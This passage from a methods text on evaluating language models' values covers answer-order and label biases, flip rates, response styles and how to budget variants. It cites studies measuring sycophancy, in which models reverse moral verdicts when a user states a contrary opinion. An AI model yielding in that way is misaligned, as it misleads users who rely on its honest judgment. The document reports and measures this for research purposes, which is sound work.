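Huang and Cai used this check in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user. They showed models 240 short moral accounts, inserted a first verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable", and measured how much a contrary opinion from the user increased the chance that the model would reverse it. This gave each account a score for how easily the model yielded on it.

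They then compared the scores from the two orders in which the prompt could list the verdicts. For the final version of Apertus v1 8B, reliability was 0.09 across the two orders and 0.98 across two wordings of the user's opinion, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A researcher who varied only the wording would have concluded that the list of vulnerable items was almost perfectly reproducible, even though reversing the order of the verdicts produced a nearly unrelated list.

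A small average change can hide large changes on individual items. In OLMo-3 7B Instruct, reversing the order of the verdicts changed the average probability of "wrong" by only 0.12 when the user applied no pressure. But the changes on individual items had a standard deviation of 0.56, meaning that the probability rose sharply on many items and fell sharply on many others. Even so, the model's sycophancy scores had a reliability of 0.71 across orders, so a score can be more stable than the answers to the basic question it is built on.

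The correlation is unaffected by any shift that is equal across all items, so a model could favour autonomy much more in one order and still have a perfect correlation. The correlation can also be low for a model whose answers barely change, if the items all have nearly the same score and small random differences decide their ranking. The average shift and the spread of scores should appear beside the correlation.

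### Why stable exam answers do not guarantee stable values

Strong models' answers can be very stable under reordering when questions have correct answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the American law school entrance exam. Each model saw the five answer options in their original order and in one shuffled order. For the six large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, 30% and 25% did. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

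For the best models, high accuracy almost guarantees this result. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of the questions correctly in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, for a total of 25 wrong answers. Any item whose answer changed must have been wrong in at least one of the two orders, so at most 25 of the 1,037 items, or 2.4%, could have changed. Value test items have no correct answers, so this limit doesn't apply and the answer to every item could change.

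Ku concludes that the small models' changes were random, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. That balance is weak evidence, since a model that favours a certain letter would also produce it. Shuffling moves the correct answer to that letter about as often as away from it. Ku's stronger evidence is that the models chose the five letters about equally often. Even without reordering, the small models gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

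Order can matter far more when questions have no correct answer, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the nuclear benchmark's arms control scenarios. Ku tested different models and measured something different, but examination results are a poor substitute for testing the value items themselves.

Some value questions, however, are not close calls. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked recent proprietary models to judge 240 short moral stories 21 times each. The three models most swayed by a user's stated opinion each gave the same verdict all 21 times on between 175 and 223 of the stories. A test made up of such items could have a low flip rate even if the model's answers to real dilemmas depended heavily on order. The flip rate is therefore worth reporting separately for items with near-unanimous answers and items with divided ones.

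Even an answer that a model gives every time can change when another part of the prompt changes. On the stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict every time, adding a user's contrary opinion raised the share of reversed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points.

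## Telling a response style from indifference, misreading and random variation

Suppose a model chooses "help him carry out the plan" when that option comes first and "try to talk him out of it" when the order is reversed. A bias towards whichever option comes first would explain this, but so would having no preference between them, or random variation between runs. When a test pairs a statement with its reverse, inconsistent answers may also mean that the model misread one of the two statements.

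The remedy depends on the explanation. Random variation requires more runs, a misread statement requires better wording, and a response style requires balanced variants. If the model is indifferent, an even split is the correct result, so nothing needs fixing.

### What each explanation predicts

A single pair of answers rarely settles the matter, but the explanations predict different patterns across many items.

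| Explanation | When the same prompt is repeated | Items most affected | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Answers change as often as between variants | Those with divided answers | None |
| Near-indifference | Answers may change or stay the same | Those where the model rates the options about equally | No common direction |
| Misread reversal | Answers mostly stay the same | Those on which the model has a firm view | Agrees with both statements where it favours the value, rejects both where it opposes it |
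| Response style | Answers mostly stay the same | Those where the model rates the options about equally | The same on most items |

Suppose a model gives the pro-autonomy answer to a forward statement with probability p and misreads the reversed statement with probability q. It then gives the pro-autonomy answer to the reversed statement with probability (1 − q)p + q(1 − p). Misreading should therefore produce a gap of q(2p − 1) between the two probabilities.

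With q = 0.2, the gap is 0.16 when p = 0.9, zero when p = 0.5 and −0.16 when p = 0.1. Misreading therefore distorts the results most when the model has a firm view, and the direction of the distortion depends on that view. A habit of agreeing always pushes answers towards "agree", and its effect is largest when the model has no firm view.

A test needs some forward statements that the model accepts and some that it rejects to tell a habit of agreeing from a misreading of the reversed statements. If the model accepts every forward statement, either explanation could account for its agreeing with both a statement and its reversal.

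### Repeating the same prompt

The simplest check for random variation is to send the same prompt again. *JEV versus LLMs* did this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. JEV compared pairs of survey responses. For example, it judged which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge. When the researchers repeated 493 requests unchanged, JEV chose the same response 98.6% of the time. When they swapped the order of the two responses, its choice changed for 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other.

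Random variation can therefore account for only about a sixth of the changes. JEV was judging texts rather than expressing values, but the same comparison works for a value test.

It needs more care when a model's answers vary a lot between runs. Call the probability of choosing "help" p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these two from the different-order rate leaves

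extra disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model picks an answer with probability 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, two runs in different orders disagree 50% of the time, and two runs in the same order disagree 46% of the time on average. An order effect of 20 percentage points therefore adds only 4 points to the rate of disagreement.

The same calculation applies to GPT-6 luna, whose answers changed on 16.8% of questions when they were repeated with the options in the same order and on 21.0% when the order was different. If each question came down to two options, this difference would imply that reordering them typically shifts the share of answers choosing a given option by about 20 percentage points. For a model this variable, running each order many times and comparing the shares of answers is better than counting changed answers.

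Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart, some answered with "yes" or "no" and others with labels standing for those words. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, both without extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but the changes cancelled out, so its average stance across the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

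Running one form of a question many times also adds little. Huang had the models rate the same courses of action on 24 forms that differed in wording, scale and direction. Random variation between repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the differences between forms in the typical model, and 27.9% in the most variable one. Even at a temperature of 1, which allows random variation, 40% of the repeated prompts produced the same rating every time. The wording and the direction of the scale mattered most, while a scale of 0 to 10 gave much the same results as one of 0 to 100.

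### Why the same pull can look large or small

A response style is easiest to see when a model has no strong preference. Huang describes this with two equations, written together as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

- θ is the model's stance on one item. Here it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning a tie. Huang calculates it from the ratings, by subtracting the average rating of one course of action from that of the other.
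- m is the model's susceptibility to the form of the question. It measures how far the form shifts the model's effective stance.
- s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. With a small s, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other around the tie.
- p₊ is the probability of choosing the course when the form favours it, and p₋ is the probability when the form works against it.

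In the restaurant item, θ could be the model's preference for helping the user. If the model tends to choose the first option, p₊ is the probability that it chooses "help" when that option comes first, and p₋ is the probability when it comes second. The table shows the results for m = 0.2 and s = 0.2.

| Stance θ | "Help" first (p₊) | "Help" second (p₋) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
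| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The model is equally susceptible in every row, but the gap falls from 0.46 to 0.04 as its preference gets stronger. A test made up of easy questions could therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

The log-odds of the two answers, where log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p), differ by the same amount in every row. They are 1 and −1 at θ = 0, and 5 and 3 at θ = 0.8. The difference always equals 2m/s, which is 2 here. A researcher who has token probabilities can compare the log-odds across items to see whether the pull is constant. This is harder with written answers, because it takes hundreds of runs to reliably distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.95.

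The parameter s is distinct from temperature, since it ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models and settings even though Huang used a temperature of 1 throughout. In two open-weight models, extended reasoning halved s at the same temperature.

Separating m from s also helps to interpret the effects of reasoning. When Huang turned on extended reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, m shrank by 59%, but s shrank about as much, so the ratio m/s hardly changed (from −1.11 to −1.21). The gap at an exact tie depends only on this ratio, so the form of the question would affect a true dilemma about as much as before. However, fewer items would be close enough to a tie to show the effect.

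### Three meanings of a small bias

Huang used the equations to examine three models whose average bias on the yes/no questions was close to zero, and reached a different conclusion about each.

GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, seems to be robust. Huang counted 17 of the 18 dilemmas as close enough to a tie for a pull to show, and the estimate of m was only −0.03. Its interval runs from −0.12 to 0.09, though, so a modest pull remains possible. The result also concerns only the words "yes" and "no". With neutral labels standing for those words, the same model had a verdict attachment of 0.22, meaning that it favored the affirmative verdict, whatever that verdict was.

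Gemini 3 Flash's firm views masked a bias, since only three dilemmas were close to a tie. In the equations, the small average comes from two opposing pulls, one towards "no" (m/s = −1.2) and one towards the first option (m/s = 0.4). At an exact tie, the pull towards "no" alone would change the probability of choosing a course from 0.77 to 0.23. This estimate depends heavily on the three close dilemmas, so it is better treated as a warning of bias than as a reliable measure of its size.

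The result for Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning is unresolved. Its s was 0.03, so its answers were almost completely one-sided except on dilemmas very close to a tie. Dilemmas further from a tie provide almost no information about m, however many times they are run.

A researcher can reduce both masking and uncertainty by including more questions where the model has little preference between the options. To find these questions, the researcher can run a pilot in which the model rates each option separately.

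The equations assume that the same curve applies to every item, that the form shifts the stance equally in both directions, and that without any pull the model is evenly divided exactly where its ratings are equal. The ratings contain errors, and the equations have no term for misreading, which would produce a different curve.

Huang tested the predictions on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. He estimated m and s from the original set, recorded his predictions, and only then decoded the new yes/no answers.

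| Pull | Average in the original dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "no" | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Towards the second option | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close, but for position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for position. All ten dilemmas were also close to a tie, so the experiment did not test the most useful prediction, that the pull becomes invisible when the model has a strong preference. The equations are useful for thinking about why biases differ between tests, but they are not yet precise enough to correct the answer to a single item.

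### Does an inconsistent choice mean indifference?

If a model has no preference between two options, always choosing the one listed first is as reasonable as tossing a coin. On this view, a choice that follows the order reflects indifference rather than bias, and averaging the two orders gives the correct result, 50%.

The comparisons of survey responses give this view some support. The table groups pairs from the interest-rate study by the probability JEV gave to its chosen answer, and leaves out pairs that JEV called a tie. The probability can be below 0.5 because JEV also had the option of a tie.

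| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Choices that changed with order | Pull towards the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% | 0.110 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% | 0.072 |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% | 0.026 |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% | 0.008 |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% | 0.0005 |

The pairs in the top row make up a fifth of the total but account for 84% of the changes, so order mattered mainly when the choice was close.

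The last column also supports the opposite view, that the inconsistency is a response style, because the changes favoured the second response in every row. In the study of uncertainty, a similar share of choices changed, but the average pull was only 0.003. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the question. Judging from the averages, the model looks nearly indifferent in both studies, with a lean towards the second response only in the interest-rate study. However, opposing pulls on different pairs could also have cancelled out in the uncertainty study.

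The two views are therefore compatible. Indifference can explain which items get inconsistent answers, while a response style explains the direction of those answers. The views conflict only when a response style is strong enough to override a real preference.

Suppose θ = 0.3, m = 0.5 and s = 0.1. Without the pull toward the first option, the model would choose "help" 95% of the time, which is a clear preference. With the pull, it chooses "help" almost always when that option comes first and only 12% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 56%, which makes the model look nearly indifferent.

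Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning appears to show a real response style. Its ratings put eight of the 18 dilemmas about half a point or more from a tie, yet its contrast between the two yes/no wordings averaged −0.91. An average so close to the limit of −1 is possible only if the wording decided its answers to nearly all the dilemmas, including most of those eight. The data behind this figure are incomplete, but the result is so large that indifference is still a poor explanation.

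Huang gives another reason to doubt that indifference is enough to explain a preference for one word. By his count, nearly all the dilemmas were close for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Yet once he had balanced the order, Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.70 towards "no", while GPT-5.4 mini had almost none. The count must depend partly on how gradually each model's answers change, since Sonnet 4.5 rated one of its "close" dilemmas at −0.95, but closeness alone evidently doesn't create the preference.

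Three kinds of data help to separate indifference from a strong pull:

- **Separate ratings.** The model rates each option without having to choose between them. Similar ratings suggest indifference, while very different ratings alongside inconsistent choices suggest a strong pull. The ratings should use scales running in both directions, because they can have biases of their own.
- **A way to decline the choice.** If the inconsistency disappears when the model can answer "either is fine", the forced choice probably caused it. If the model passes over that answer and still follows the order, indifference is less likely. A model may also avoid or overuse the middle answer out of habit, so this evidence should not stand alone.
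- **A small change to the case.** The restaurant item could put a tenth, half or all of the user's savings at stake. If the model is indifferent and has only a weak pull, a small change should be enough to produce the same choice in both orders. The larger the change it takes, the stronger the pull.

When a model's choices are inconsistent and its ratings are close, a researcher can report a tie, along with the direction of the response bias. If the ratings are far apart, they are better evidence of what the model favours, because averaging the inconsistent choices would understate the preference.

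### Position as a substitute for content

An extreme way to study close calls is to remove the information a model needs to choose. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, showing them the four answers but not the question.

Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items and was right 29.2% of the time. A was the correct answer more often than any other letter, so the habit of choosing A was enough by itself to score 28.7%. The model's score is therefore little evidence that it recognised any correct answers, even though it is above the 25% expected from guessing.

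Ovcharov separated habit from knowledge by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses only by position averages exactly 25% over the four versions, however strong its habit, because it is right only when the correct answer is in the position it chooses. Anything above 25% comes from the content of the answers. By this measure, GPT-5.6 gained 26.5 points from content and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models gained no more than about 3.

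A similar check works for a value test. The researcher removes the story about the user's savings, keeps the two courses of action and runs both orders. If the model now picks whichever option is in a particular position, position is deciding the answer in the absence of the story. If it still favours "help him carry out the plan" in both orders, the wording of the options may also be influencing its answers to the full item.

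The size of the pull in this check should not be used to correct the result for the full item, because removing the story may bring the model closer to a tie. Under Huang's equations, the same susceptibility has a larger effect near a tie.

Khan and colleagues found a related pattern when they degraded a model instead of the question, by storing its weights with less and less precision. At three bits per weight, Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of their two models, answered 25.4% of four-option questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Its answers differed between two orders of the options 75% of the time, which also matches random guessing.

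The damaged model's choices were not random, though. It scored 0.62 on a measure of how far the chosen positions departed from an even split, where always choosing the same position scores 0.75. Because of how the researchers paired the answer orders, a model that always chose the same position would also have changed its answer 75% of the time. The chosen positions therefore showed a strong habit that the flip rate could not distinguish from guessing.

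With four bits, a simulation of independent random errors predicted slightly more flips than the model produced, but almost no preference for a position (0.06, compared with an actual 0.53). A model may therefore have a response style even if its answers flip no more often than random errors would make them.

The strength of such a habit can be partly accidental. When Khan and colleagues added random noise of about the same size as the three-bit rounding errors, the departure from an even split was 0.45 in one draw and 0.24 in another. The model was small and badly damaged, so the figures are weak evidence about leading models, but the experiment shows that random noise can produce a consistent habit.

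### When a pull counts as a response style

Calling a bias a "style" suggests that it belongs to the model rather than to one question. The bias should therefore have the same direction across items, repeated runs and instruments before we use the term.

**Across items**, the researcher can count how many close calls lean each way. If the items had no common direction, nine or more out of ten would lean the same way only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the items as independent, so ten versions of the same story do not count as ten items. An average alone is not enough, because two items with large pulls can outweigh eight with small pulls in the other direction.

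**Across repeated runs**, a response style should appear on different days as well as in consecutive calls. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same model name and without extended reasoning. A measure of its preference for an answer position shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while its contrast between the "approve" and "oppose" wordings stayed at −0.273. The position estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts, but larger comparisons found a similar drop. Huang could not identify the cause. Researchers who add data to an old test should first repeat some of the original prompts and check each effect separately.

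A researcher cannot assume that a model's response bias has the same direction across instruments. Meyer and colleagues measure response bias as both a pull towards one end of a rating scale and a pull towards one labelled option, but a model can have the first without the second.

Changing the answer labels can reverse a model's preference for a position. Huang ran his questions both with the words "yes" and "no" and with other labels standing for them. With the words themselves, Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning leaned towards the option printed last (−0.13). It leaned towards the first option when the labels were plus and minus signs (0.13), and more strongly when they were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" (0.21). With A and B, it had almost no lean (0.01). It would therefore be misleading to say that this model has "a recency bias".

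GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the affirmative verdict with all five sets of labels that Huang tried, at all three levels of reasoning, and the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. But this preference mostly disappeared when Huang rewrote the whole question. A preference can therefore be stable across labels and still depend on how the researcher reverses the question.

For most value tests, the accurate description will be narrow, such as "a tendency to choose the first option in two-option questions labelled A and B". A claim about the model's general response style needs the same result from at least one other kind of test.

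## How many variants to run on a fixed budget

Reversing statements, reordering options and repeating prompts all multiply the number of calls to a model. On a fixed budget, running more variants of each item means testing fewer items. The best way to divide the budget depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Counting the calls

The number of calls is a product:

calls = items × directions × orders × label mappings × repeats

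A *label mapping* assigns a letter to each answer. A test with 100 two-option items, two statement directions, two answer orders, two label mappings and five repeats takes 100 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 4,000 calls per model, or 40,000 for ten models. Dropping the second label mapping halves the number of calls, and running each variant once instead of five times cuts it by 80%.

Balancing answer order takes more runs when items have more options. The table compares rotation, which uses K orders for K options, with the full set of K! orders. It assumes 200 items, each with one statement direction, one label mapping and no repeats.

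| Options per item | Calls with rotation | Calls with every order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 144,000 |

Each new option adds 200 calls to the rotations but multiplies the number of calls for the full set of answer orders by the new number of options. With ten options, the rotations take 2,000 calls and the full set takes about 726 million.

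### More items or more variants?

Suppose each answer scores 1 if it favours autonomy and 0 if it doesn't, and the result is the average score. This average is uncertain for two reasons: the researcher could have written other items, and could have shown the same items in other variants. With n items and r variants of each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

σ²(item)/n + σ²(item × variant)/(nr)

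- σ(item) is the standard deviation of the items' own averages. It is large if a model nearly always favours autonomy on some items and hardly ever on others.
- σ(item × variant) is how much single answers to an item vary around that item's average. With one run per variant, it includes the random variation between runs.

The formula assumes that the variants are balanced, so any pull that affects every item equally cancels out. The table shows three ways to divide 400 calls, using invented standard deviations of 0.40 for items and 0.30 for variants.

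| Design | Variance from items | Variance from variants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, once each | 0.000400 | 0.000225 | 0.025 |
| 200 items, twice each | 0.000800 | 0.000225 | 0.032 |
| 100 items, four times each | 0.001600 | 0.000225 | 0.043 |

The part from variants depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row. The part from items grows as the number of items falls. If a new item uses no more of the budget than a new variant, running as many items as possible once each gives the most precise average.

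New items usually do cost more, because someone has to write them and other people have to check them. If preparing an item costs c(item) and each call costs c(call), the variance for a given total cost is lowest when

r = [σ(item × variant)/σ(item)] × √[c(item)/c(call)]

Survey statisticians use the same rule to decide how many people to interview in each neighbourhood. If preparing an item costs as much as 100 calls, the example gives r = 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 variants per item. The exact number matters little, since four variants per item would give a standard error only about 1% above the minimum, but a single variant would give one about 17% above it.

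A pilot can provide estimates of the two standard deviations. If 50 items each appear in four variants, the average variance within items estimates σ²(item × variant). The variance of the 50 item averages, minus a quarter of that average within-item variance, estimates σ²(item).

The formula treats the variants as a sample from many possible ones, such as different wordings. If a test covers every possible order, such as both orders of a two-option item, differences between orders add no uncertainty, and only the random variation between runs remains. The standard error for 200 items run twice would then be between 0.028 and 0.032, still above the 0.025 for 400 items.

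Huang went to the opposite extreme, making 1.35 million calls on 20 dilemmas, or about 2,900 calls per dilemma for each model and reasoning setting. This suited his purpose of separating the effects of many question forms. But he points out that his intervals rest on at most 18 dilemmas, however many calls he makes. If dilemmas varied as much as the items in the example, the standard error of an average over 18 of them couldn't fall below 0.40/√18 = 0.09.

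### What a fixed order costs

Suppose the researcher always prints the autonomy option first, and this raises every item's score by 0.10. With 400 items, the standard error is still about 0.025, so the 95% interval extends about 0.05 either side of a result that is, on average, 0.10 too high. The interval would contain the true average only about 2% of the time. With 4,000 items, it would be narrower and would almost certainly exclude the true average.

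For the fixed-order design, the bias and standard error combine to give a typical error of √(0.10² + 0.025²) = 0.103. The design with 200 items in both orders has a typical error of 0.032, although it covers half as many items. With these numbers, showing each item in both orders gives a smaller typical error than a fixed order whenever the bias is larger than 0.02.

A third option is to show each item once and choose its order at random. The pull then adds 0.10 to some items and subtracts it from others, so it has no systematic effect on the average. The random draw raises the standard error only from 0.0250 to 0.0255, and giving each order to exactly half of the items removes that increase. An average over many items therefore keeps the precision of 400 items and is protected against the bias of a fixed order.

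This design's weakness is that it doesn't show how the model would answer the same item in the other order. Comparing the two halves of the test estimates the average position pull, but doesn't give a flip rate. The researcher also can't tell whether the answer to the restaurant item depended on the order used.

Showing a random subset of items in both orders gives an estimate of the flip rate with few extra calls. With 400 calls, a researcher could show 300 items once and another 50 in both orders. The standard error of the average would be about 0.026. If the model's answer flipped on ten of the 50 items, the estimated flip rate would be 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

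### When the items are fixed

These calculations treat the items as a sample of the autonomy questions someone could have written. If the claim is only about the items in the test, as when reporting a model's score on a published benchmark, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, so the first part of the formula disappears.

When the set of items is fixed, the standard error depends only on the total number of calls. For 100 items, it is 0.030 with one variant each and 0.015 with four. Extra variants are then the only way to make the score more precise, and they help far more than in a test that can add items. But the smaller standard error applies only to the score on those 100 items. For a claim about how much the model favours autonomy in general, the standard error with four variants is still 0.043.

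### How much extra orders improved results

Khan and colleagues measured how much accuracy each extra answer order added for their two small Qwen3 models on four-option factual questions, averaging the answer probabilities over one to four rotations. The table includes a version of the smaller model with its weights stored in four bits, which damaged it badly.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Gain from two orders | Gain from four orders | Answers that differ between single orders | Answers that still differ between averages of four |
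|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | +3.2 points | +3.8 points | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | +3.5 points | +5.3 points | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, four bits | 35.1% | +5.3 points | +12.6 points | 64% | 31% |

For the undamaged models, most of the gain came from adding a second answer order, while for the damaged model every added order helped, up to the fourth. The damaged model chose the first option 78% of the time, and two or three rotations can't put every option first equally often. The more strongly a model favors one position, the more important it is to run the full balanced set of orders.

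Averaging also largely corrected the models' overconfidence. With one order, the undamaged smaller model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 but was right only 49% of the time. Averaging four orders lowered that probability to 0.58 and raised accuracy to 55%. In a value test, a single order would probably also make a model's preferences look firmer than they are. It is less clear how far the other gains carry over to value tests, because both models are small and the questions used here have correct answers.

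Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared three ways of using ten calls. Six open-weight models graded stories and summaries from 1 to 5, using a list of what each score means. One design used ten balanced orders of the list: its five rotations and the five rotations of its reverse. Another used ten random orders, and the third repeated the usual order ten times. The researchers measured how closely each model's average scores correlated with human ratings.

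Across six models and two datasets, the balanced orders clearly beat the repeated one in 8 of 12 comparisons and never clearly lost. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of 12. Ten balanced orders improved on a single call, and the next table shows how much of that improvement each design with fewer calls achieved.

| Calls per text | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
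| One, usual order | 0% |
| Ten, usual order repeated | 8% |
| Three, different orders | 70% |
| Five, different orders | 87% |
| Ten, different orders | 100% |

The repeats added so little partly because the models ran at a temperature of zero and gave nearly the same answer each time. Sampling at a higher temperature would make repeats more informative, but it wouldn't remove position bias. Xu and colleagues found that it stayed about the same at temperatures from 0 to 1.

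The comparison of balanced and random orders is less informative about value tests because it uses a correlation, which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Random orders are also often unbalanced when each item gets only a few calls.

Order also affected results on individual prompts more than it affected the correlations. When the models graded four responses to the same prompt, switching from the repeated order to balanced orders changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the top-scoring response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, even though the model had almost no average preference for a position.

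Adding instructions or examples did not remove the need to vary the order of the scores. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore the order, the estimated position preference stayed at 99% of its original strength. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

### GYROval's thirty repeats

The value benchmark *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) used most of its model calls to repeat scenarios. It tested 20 models on 225 scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, and scored each model by the share of its answers that fell on the secular or emancipative side. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times on 17 of the models and 50 times on the other three, at a temperature of zero and always with the options in the same order.

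Thirty runs of 225 scenarios produce 6,750 answers, but the models almost always repeated themselves. The *design effect* shows how much such repetition reduces the information in the data:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. The median ρ was 0.985, so the design effect for 30 runs is 1 + 0.985 × 29 = 29.6. The 6,750 answers therefore contain about as much information as 228 independent ones, which means that for a typical model, 29 of the 30 runs added almost nothing. Didenko and colleagues report a median effective sample size of 227, so they use the scenario as their unit of analysis.

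The fixed order is a more serious problem. A simple text-matching rule could identify the secular or emancipative answer in 141 scenarios, and that answer was the second option in 129 of them (91.5%). If the other scenarios are similar, a preference for the second option that adds 0.10 to its share and takes 0.10 from the first option's will make a model's score too high by 0.10 × (0.915 − 0.085) = 0.083.

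Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this. They mention a pilot that found no substantial order effects, but its records don't show how many items or which models it covered. They plan a rerun in both orders. Showing every scenario once in each order would take 450 calls per model, about 7% of the 6,750. Using both orders still wouldn't remove every difference between the options, because the second option was also slightly longer and more hedged on average.

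The benchmark's main result is that models kept similar ranks across decision roles, topics, two languages and two temperatures. But the options appeared in the same order in all conditions, so a stable preference for the second option would raise a model's score in each of them and could contribute to the stable ranking.

Didenko and colleagues also cite earlier evidence against relying on repeats. In a study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement rate was slightly higher when the calls covered different orders (62.5%) than when the same budget was used for more samples without reordering (60.9%). In a statistical model by Žatuchin, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

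### Estimating the label pull on a few items

A researcher with access to answer probabilities can correct for a *label pull*, a preference for an option because of its letter, number or symbol, without reordering every item. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed, works in four steps:

1. Pick about 5% of the items at random and run all K rotations on them.
2. For each of these items, average the log-probability of each label over the rotations, convert the averages back to probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. Every answer has appeared under every label once, so the influence of content cancels and what remains is the model's preference for the labels.
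3. Average these label preferences over the items.
4. Run every other item once, divide each label's probability by the model's average preference for that label, and rescale.

Suppose a model's average preferences for A, B, C and D are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. On a new item it gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.10, so A leads. Dividing each probability by the matching average preference gives 1.10, 1.20, 0.80 and 0.67. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives corrected probabilities of 0.29, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.18, so B now leads.

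For 1,000 items with four options, this takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls instead of 4,000. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated preferences changed little when they used between 2% and 20% of the items.

The saving depends on assuming that the label preference is the same on every item. Preferences estimated on one exam subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the preference again whenever the material changes. Researchers running a value test should estimate it on that test's own items, with its own labels.

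PriDe also has two limits that matter for value tests. Ok and colleagues found that it doesn't lower the flip rate, so answers to single items stay as unstable as before. It also needs probabilities, for which Zheng and colleagues substituted 100 sampled answers per prompt when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that rate, the 1,150 prompts would take 115,000 calls, far more than running all four rotations and reading the written answers.

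### Running half of a crossed design

To tell apart a model's preferences for a verdict, a label and a position, Huang's full design varies whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", whether A stands for "yes" or "no", and which answer comes first. Using every combination gives eight variants per item, from which to estimate eight quantities. Four are the model's stance, verdict attachment, label pull and position pull. The other four are interactions, which measure how one effect changes with another feature.

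If the interactions are negligible, four variants are enough. The answer supporting the action must be "yes" in two of them, labeled A in two and listed first in two, and no two of these features may always occur together. The table shows such a set, with invented results for the question of whether the model approves of helping with the restaurant plan.

| Verb in the question | Answers as printed | Answer that supports helping | Share of runs supporting helping |
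|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | A for yes, B for no | Yes, A, first | 0.90 |
| Approve | A for no, B for yes | Yes, B, second | 0.70 |
| Oppose | B for no, A for yes | No, B, first | 0.50 |
| Oppose | B for yes, A for no | No, A, second | 0.30 |

The average share is 0.60, a mild preference for helping. Each pull is a difference between two pairs of rows:

- The verdict attachment is (0.90 + 0.70)/2 − (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40, a strong preference for "yes".
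- The position pull is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 − (0.70 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 towards the first answer.
- The label pull is (0.90 + 0.30)/2 − (0.70 + 0.50)/2 = 0, so the model has no preference between A and B.

With only four variants, each estimate also includes one of the interactions. This matters most for the stance estimate. In these variants, A always comes first when the question uses "approve", and B always comes first when it uses "oppose". If the model tends to answer "yes" when A comes first and "no" when B comes first, its answers will seem to support helping in all four variants, whatever its view of the plan.

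Using the other four variants would reverse the direction of this error, so a researcher can run one set of four on a random half of the items and the other set on the rest. This takes half as many runs as the full design, and the interactions cancel in the average over items, though they can still distort the result for any single item. Running all eight variants on a few items shows whether the interactions are large enough to matter.

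### Sending extra variants to unstable items

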